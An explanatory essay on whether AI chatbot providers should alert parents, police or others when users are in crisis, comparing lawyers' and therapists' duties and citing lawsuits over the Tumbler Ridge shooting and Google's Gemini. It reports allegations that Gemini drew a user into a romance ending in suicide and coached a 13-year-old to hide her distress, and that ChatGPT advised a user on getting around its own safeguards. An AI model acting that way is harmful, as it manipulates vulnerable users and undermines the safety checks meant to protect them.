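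Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Its funding from OpenAI makes this harsh rating somewhat more credible. Even perfect alerts would reach only parents with linked accounts, and the Youth AI Safety Institute has argued that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

### What the law requires

No US law in the table below requires a provider to alert a parent to a crisis.

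| Law or bill | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (federal) | In force since April 2000 | Services aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | For users of any age, a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human |
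| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | For all users of companion chatbots, a protocol on suicide and self-harm. For known minors, reminders every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material |
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | Introduced October 2025 | Would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification |

California's extra duties apply only to users whom the company *knows* to be minors. This gives a company some reason not to find out users' ages, although age prediction makes it harder to claim it didn't know. The GUARD Act would remove this incentive by making every user prove their age. It would also shut out a teenager who has nobody else to talk to, even if she understands well what a chatbot is.

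### Two sixteen-year-olds

Imagine Leah, who is 16, writes to an AI assistant that she wants to die tonight. She has failed an exam and her boyfriend has left her. The assistant asks whether she is in immediate danger and who is at home. She says she doesn't trust herself to be alone, that her parents are downstairs, and that they got her through a bad time last winter. But she doesn't want to tell them, because she is sure nothing can help her now.

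Her certainty that nothing can help, not her age, suggests that she lacks the ability to decide, because she can't give any weight to the help that worked last winter. If a gentle reminder of that help doesn't change her mind, she probably meets all three conditions in paragraph (b). The mildest effective measure is for her to go downstairs now. The assistant can suggest a first sentence, such as "I'm not safe by myself tonight," give her a crisis line number and keep talking with her.

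If Leah refuses and the danger remains, the provider should alert her mother through the linked account. The assistant should tell Leah first, unless warning her would put her in more danger. The provider should say in the alert that Leah may be at risk of suicide and needs someone with her now, but needn't mention the exam or the boyfriend. If neither parent responds quickly, the provider should try emergency services.

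Daniel, also 16, sends much the same first message. His father, who is the linked parent, beats him, and his mother takes his father's side. Last year a teacher told his father that Daniel seemed depressed, and the beating that followed put Daniel in hospital.

Daniel may meet the same three conditions as Leah, and he is in at least as much danger. The cases differ in whom the provider should tell. Daniel's father clearly fails Comment 18's check on recipients, so the reviewers should block the alert to him. The assistant can ask Daniel about an aunt, a school counselor or a friend's parent, and offer a crisis line or a child-protection hotline. If Daniel is in immediate danger and can't or won't get help, the provider should contact emergency services and pass on the warning about his father.

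The provider doesn't have to decide whether the boy is telling the truth or exaggerating because he is angry with a strict parent. Someone else can keep him safe tonight, and a child-protection agency can investigate later. If the provider wrongly believes him, his father learns of the crisis a little late, which is a much smaller harm than alerting a father who put his son in hospital.

OpenAI's page on parental controls doesn't describe any check for a dangerous parent. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time, and that parent is notified if he unlinks the account. The assistant should therefore warn Daniel about the notice before he changes anything. The institute's own test shows how easy it is to overlook this danger. One of its invented users was a 14-year-old girl who told ChatGPT that contacting her abusive father would put her in danger. The institute counted the missing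 parental alert as a failure, but a real girl in her position might have been safer without one.

### A birthday or a judgment

Under a fixed rule, parents have a role until their child turns 18 and lose it that day. Comment 9 suggests judging the individual instead. Both approaches lead to the same result for Leah, but in other cases their results often differ.

| User | Fixed age rule | Judging the individual |
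|---|---|---|
| Daniel, 16 | Alert the linked parent | Alert someone safe |
| A 17-year-old who has suicidal thoughts, but has told her therapist and is following their safety plan | Alert the linked parent | No alert, because she is dealing with the danger |
| A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old planning the same risky diet | The same response | A simpler explanation for the younger one, and an earlier suggestion to involve an adult |
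| A student of 19 in the same state as Leah, who has named no trusted contact | No alert | Protective action may be justified |

Families can know in advance what the fixed rule will do, and a company can apply it to 100 million teenagers without assessing the maturity of each one. Such assessments would favor articulate teenagers, who may be no safer than others, and would require the company to collect more intimate information about every teenager. Reviewers would also apply their own ideas of how a sensible 15-year-old behaves.

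But when the provider has to guess a user's age, the fixed rule also depends on a judgment, often a poor one. Even a verified age is weak evidence about a particular user's situation at the time. It doesn't show whether a father is violent or whether a therapist already knows about the problem.

A provider can reasonably use age to set defaults, such as content limits and whether parental alerts are available. These protections are mild, and mistakes are fairly easy to correct. A disclosure can't be undone, so before making one, reviewers should consider the individual's situation and who would receive the information. New York's second exception requires a substantial risk of imminent, serious harm, which is a suitable threshold for overriding a capable teenager's wish to keep a secret.

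Neither approach handles an eighteenth birthday well. When ChatGPT identifies a linked user as 18, parental controls end and the alerts stop, even if she was in crisis the week before. Adults can use Trusted Contact, but she would have to set it up and wait for someone to accept. A month before her birthday, OpenAI could ask whether she wants to name a contact, either the same parent or someone else. The new arrangement could then start the day the old one ends.

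## Permission, duty and who answers for mistakes

Under paragraph (b), a lawyer "may" take protective action but never has to. Suppose Ms. M's lawyer finds out that her son is draining her account. The lawyer might only keep warning her, because she depends on her son for almost everything else, while another lawyer might report him. The rule allows either choice if Ms. M meets all three conditions.

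A lawyer with this permission must still do competent work, and a client who loses her savings because her lawyer ignored an obvious danger may sue. But the permission leaves room for judgment when acting and waiting could both do harm. An older Texas rule left less room. Under it, a lawyer "shall" take reasonable action to get a guardian or other protection for a client who seems legally incompetent and in need of it (reprinted in *In re Wyatt's Case*, Supreme Court of New Hampshire, 2009). A lawyer afraid of breaking such a rule has a reason to petition for a guardian when in doubt.

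An AI provider with the same permission could decide never to alert anyone. Several lawsuits now raise whether the law should allow that.

### The therapist's duty

American therapists often have a duty to act where lawyers are only permitted to. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar, thought him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

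In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect other people from a dangerous patient. The duty begins when a therapist determines, or should have determined, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists in California can now meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit them to, and four that do neither.

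Unlike Rule 1.14, which protects the client, the *Tarasoff* duty protects people a patient might hurt. The nearest equivalent for lawyers is Rule 1.6(b)(1), which permits but does not require disclosure when anyone is in deadly danger. If Poddar had confided in a lawyer under today's Model Rules, the lawyer could have warned Tarasoff but would not have had to. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, sees reasons to extend the therapist's duty to patients who may harm themselves, although courts have sometimes rejected such claims on the facts.

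Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, has wondered whether the duty to warn should apply when people use a chatbot in place of a therapist. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) also mentions a suggestion by OpenAI's founder that conversations with AI tools might get the same confidentiality as conversations with therapists. Therapists' confidentiality has an exception for serious danger, so a company that wants the same protection can hardly object to the exception in principle.

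### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had suspended the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, when she was 17. A lawsuit claims the account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI discussed telling the police but decided the chats didn't meet its threshold, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Several employees had urged senior leaders to alert the police, according to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, which cites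 the Wall Street Journal. She later opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

OpenAI's threshold was stricter than the lawyers' exception, which also covers a present and substantial threat of later harm. An attack eight months away is not immediate, but the threat may already be real. A lawyer who had read the chats might have decided that they didn't meet the broader test either, and nobody can be sure that the police would have prevented the shooting. Closing the account protected nobody once she had opened another, but OpenAI could also have considered something milder than calling the police, such as contacting a parent or a child-welfare agency.

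Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge last spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI has since pledged to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up procedures for referring potential threats to the police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia's government, which sued OpenAI in September, alleges that the company never delivered the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The reported pledges don't include a new threshold or specify who would apply it.

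Many victims and witnesses are suing too. Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes a claim filed in British Columbia in March. The claim alleges that OpenAI's moderators saw an imminent risk of serious harm and that its leaders declined to tell the police. Families of seven other victims sued in California in April, and 30 people present at the shooting followed in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the provincial premier complained that OpenAI had abandoned mediation.

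OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' cases. It argues that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, because they raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). There was no known ruling by early December.

In the latest ruling, issued on 3 December, federal judge Corley ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley found that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to keep the logs sealed, or shown that the federal law against disclosing users' electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. Corley did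 not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

### Thirty-eight flags

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, killed himself on 2 October 2025, about two months after he started using Google's Gemini. His father sued Google in March 2026. The complaint alleges that Gemini encouraged Gavalas to believe they were in a romance, and then to take his own life so that they could be together. It also alleges that the chatbot sent him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026).

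The complaint says Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but Google never restricted or suspended it. The flags are not independent pieces of evidence, because a detector that misclassifies a long story once may do so every evening. A Google spokesperson said the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. But so many flags were a good reason for a person to read the chats and consider whether Gavalas still knew it was a fantasy. Lior's summary of the complaint mentions no human review.

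Google also says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to crisis hotlines several times, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. If both sides are right about the facts, the assistant took some of the mildest measures available, they failed, and the provider did not try anything stronger.

Google asked the court in May to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable target for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports that Google added in July that nobody can base an injury claim on words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model, citing the First Amendment's protection of free speech. There is no known ruling on the request.

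In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, rejected a free-speech defense at an early stage and let most claims proceed against Google and Character.AI over the suicide of a teenager, Sewell Setzer. She found that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Brittain, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*, 2025). She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). In January 2026 Google and Character.AI settled several families' suits without admitting liability in the filings (Fortune, 2026). The settlements leave no ruling on whether a provider must warn anyone.

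Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that when courts do rule, their decisions could become de facto standards. If so, judges will base those standards on the worst outcomes. A jury that knows about a death may find the warning signs obvious, but it will not see the thousands of similar conversations that ended harmlessly.

### Should the law require a warning?

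Lior's main argument for a duty follows the reasoning behind *Tarasoff*, that the law may require people to act if they have special knowledge of a serious threat and can do something about it. Most AI companies already have systems that detect alarming conversations. A duty to warn would also let courts ask what a company knew and did without first settling whether a chatbot's output is a product or speech.

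*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) makes a related moral argument by comparing chatbots with novels and video games. A novelist can't change a book that someone is already reading, while a game company can update its game and monitor how people play. AI companies have less control over content than game companies do, but they can still restrict a chatbot after its release and monitor its use. Voinea and colleagues conclude that AI companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even though they can't fully control what a chatbot writes. That responsibility is a good reason to make chatbots safer, but it doesn't show that companies should also report their users.

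Lior also thinks a duty is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because companies owe their users less confidentiality. This is the weakest part of the case, because a disclosure that weak privacy law allows can still do harm. A mother in a custody dispute could lose as much if a chatbot company reported her suicidal thoughts as if her therapist did.

One argument against a duty is that even trained therapists find violence hard to predict, and the people who review flagged chats usually aren't clinicians. Most alarms about rare dangers are false, so a broad duty could lead companies to send the police to the homes of many harmless people. Poddar named his victim, but a user who writes about violence often names nobody, which leaves the company unsure whom to warn.

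A duty could also increase surveillance. A therapist hears what a few dozen patients choose to say, whereas a provider looking for threats might have to search hundreds of millions of people's private conversations about legal, medical and romantic matters. Lior warns that governments could then collect and misuse this material, and might violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

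A company that fears liability for what it knows might monitor its users less. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness, but a company can reduce its monitoring gradually and give other reasons, such as cost or privacy. Lior therefore proposes a narrow duty that would begin only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case.

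This would avoid many false reports, but it would give companies a reason not to review flags. A company whose software flagged an account 38 times would have no duty to warn as long as nobody read the chats. The law would also have to require someone to review serious flags within a fixed time. New York and California already require companion chatbots to have protocols for suicidal users, and those protocols could include a deadline for review.

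Whether the provider must tell someone after the review, or only may, should depend on who is in danger. When users are a danger only to themselves, telling someone may make things worse, for example if the person told is Daniel's father, who beats him. Permission is better in these cases because it lets the reviewers consider whom they would be telling. But a person whom a user credibly threatens to kill hasn't chosen the risk and can't guard against it without knowing about it. For these threats, the duty that 29 states place on therapists is a better model than the permission lawyers have.

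### Who made the decision?

Lawyers can have a broad permission partly because other rules keep them loyal to the client, and because someone can punish them for abusing it. Most of these safeguards are weaker or missing for AI assistants.

| | Lawyer | AI assistant and provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices, decides and acts | Usually one lawyer whom the client can name | Software flags the chat, staff review it, managers may decide, and the assistant keeps talking |
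| Whom they serve | A defined client | The user, and sometimes also a parent, school or employer |
| Confidentiality | Rule 1.6, with listed exceptions | The provider's own policies and whatever privacy law applies |
| Self-interest | Fees | Keeping users, avoiding lawsuits, protecting its reputation |
| Who can punish mistakes | A disciplinary body or court that can end the lawyer's career, and clients who sue | Courts and some regulators, but no licensing body |

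If reports of the Tumbler Ridge case are right, software flagged the danger and employees were alarmed, but senior leaders decided not to call the police. The employees who had studied the chats did not have the authority to make that decision. Mother Jones has also reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards. OpenAI's staff had judged her too dangerous to keep as a user, but she was still able to use a second account.

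Law firms divide their work too, so a paralegal may be the first to notice that a client is confused, while a partner may decide what to do. But the conduct rules make supervising lawyers responsible for their staff's conduct, so a disciplinary body can ask a particular lawyer why she did nothing. A provider could copy this by naming one senior employee to answer for each serious case, who could act on it but would have to read the reviewers' opinion before acting.

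The provider's own interests can bias its decisions about whether to report. Fear of lawsuits may lead it to report too many people, or to avoid looking for problems. It may also lose a customer by raising an alert, and it may see a user who talks to the assistant for six hours a day as a success. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers the allegation, which no court has tested, that OpenAI's executives put its public image ahead of public safety. Lawyers have selfish motives too, and the dissenting justices thought Eugster had one, but unlike a provider, a lawyer who acts on them can lose the right to practice.

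### Protectors who serve two people

Even a lawyer with good motives can do harm while working for both the person who needs protection and someone who wants power over that person.

The Ohio Supreme Court's *Dayton Bar Ass'n v. Parisi* (2012) concerned Sylvia Demming, a 93-year-old woman who said that a nursing home was holding her against her will. Her lawyer, Georgianna Parisi, worried about Demming's finances and saw that she was confused. In November 2007 Parisi asked a court to make her Demming's guardian, supported by a doctor's diagnosis of dementia. Seven weeks later she had Demming sign a document giving Parisi durable power of attorney, although she had told the court that Demming was incompetent. The next month Parisi withdrew her application and filed a new one to make Demming's niece the guardian. She then used the power of attorney to pay herself $18,820 in legal fees without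 the court's approval.

Parisi argued that Rule 1.14 let her represent both women. The court disagreed, holding that a guardianship application is adverse to the person it concerns even if she would be better off with a guardian. It agreed with ABA Formal Opinion 96-404 that a lawyer may not petition on behalf of a relative, "however well-intentioned". Parisi returned the money. The court suspended her for six months but stayed the whole suspension, so she could keep practicing if she committed no further misconduct.

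Donald Wyatt took more care than Eugster but received a longer suspension. He had been David Stacy's personal lawyer since 1998. In 2001 Stacy agreed to a voluntary conservatorship in a deal for his mother's financial support, and a court appointed Wyatt's friend Michel Brault as conservator. Wyatt then represented both men. Brault soon told Stacy to ask his permission before consulting Wyatt about anything new. Brault was the person Stacy was most likely to have a complaint about, and he now controlled Stacy's access to his own lawyer.

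In March 2002, Wyatt had good reason to worry about the mental health of Stacy, who was in the hospital. Wyatt researched the ethics rules, consulted other lawyers, and advised Brault and Stacy's wife to consider a guardianship limited to medical decisions. He told them to hire their own lawyer, but he also prepared their supporting affidavits and charged the work to Stacy's estate. He never discussed the guardianship with Stacy.

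At the hearing, the judge offered to appoint a different lawyer for Stacy, but Wyatt thought it best to advise Stacy about the case himself. The judge appointed Brault and Stacy's wife as temporary guardians, with nobody there to argue Stacy's side. A week later Stacy asked whether Wyatt was representing the guardians against him, and Wyatt replied, "no, of course not".

The New Hampshire court suspended Wyatt for two years. He pointed out that a judge had found Stacy incapacitated, but the court answered that this result could not justify how he had pursued it. Wyatt's research may well have helped him assess Stacy's condition, but it couldn't make up for not talking with Stacy or for his work for the other side.

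Wyatt also cited the Texas "shall" rule in his defense. The court held that the rule didn't apply to him, but his attempt shows another risk of turning a permission into a duty. A provider that gave a user's chats to the user's relatives could likewise claim that the law left it no choice.

AI providers often serve both the person or institution that supplies an assistant and whoever uses it. A lawsuit filed in November 2026 raised the position of parents in this arrangement, in the case of a 13-year-old girl who had used Gemini on a school laptop. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by lawyers who brought the case, alleges that Gemini coached her to hide her distress from her family, and that neither her family nor the school received an alert.

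An alert can also go to the wrong party. A care home might give its residents an assistant and have its alerts sent to the manager. Suppose a resident tells the assistant, as Demming told Parisi, that the home is keeping her there against her will. If the manager receives a notice that she is distressed and confused, the home learns of her complaint and gains a reason to dismiss it. The provider should tell her at the start who receives alerts and let her choose an outside contact. If it passes on a complaint about the home, it should send it to an adult-protective agency.

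### What could stand in for discipline

Professional discipline is slow. The Ohio court ruled on Parisi more than four years after her first guardianship application, Wyatt was suspended seven years after the hearing, and Eugster received his 18-month suspension about five years after his petition. The discipline came too late to protect their clients, but it gave other lawyers a reason to behave better and required each lawyer to explain their conduct to someone they did not employ.

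A provider needs a substitute that works faster and covers far more cases. The provider should first notify the user, because she can't challenge a decision she doesn't know about. Stacy, for example, had to ask his own lawyer whose side the lawyer was on. The notice should explain what worried the reviewers, what they did, whom they told and how to object. The provider can delay notice if it would endanger someone, as it might when a user is planning an attack, but should set a date to reconsider the delay.

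The provider should also record each serious decision, including decisions to do nothing. The record should include who reviewed the chat, what they concluded about the user's ability and the danger, which milder measures they considered, and whether anyone overruled them. Such a record would make it easier to establish what OpenAI's employees advised in June 2025 and why its leaders disagreed. Because the record would be sensitive, the provider should store only the parts of the chat that the decision relied on, restrict who can read them, and delete them after a fixed period.

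An appeal should go to someone who had no part in the original decision and whose pay doesn't depend on keeping users or on the number of alerts. A user who has lost her account could get it back within days. An alert to her sister is harder to undo, but the provider can tell the sister it was a mistake and remove the warning from the user's history so it doesn't influence the next reviewer. Relatives should also be able to complain, including about a failure to act. The disciplinary case against Wyatt began with a complaint from Stacy's sister, which Stacy later adopted as his own.

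Notice and appeal do little for people the provider overlooked, so someone outside the company has to look for them. An auditor could regularly examine samples of three kinds of cases: those in which the provider alerted somebody, those in which reviewers decided against it, and those in which nobody reviewed the flag. OpenAI's decision about Van Rootselaar belongs in the second group, and the Gavalas flags may belong in the third. The auditor should also test whether the system misses people in danger, and publish the error rates without identifying anyone.

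An audit will achieve little if the company can choose what the auditor sees. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner, an independent official, later ordered the company to produce documents for an investigation of the case. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The company is entitled to contest an order it considers too broad, but an auditor who had to go to court for each set of records could not check thousands of decisions a year.

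The law should therefore give auditors access in advance, under strict confidentiality, and stop the provider from dismissing an auditor for an unwelcome finding. A regulator would also need the power to fine a provider that ignores an auditor's findings, or to suspend its alert system until the provider fixes it. During a suspension, the assistant should still offer crisis lines and other help that reveals nothing about the user.
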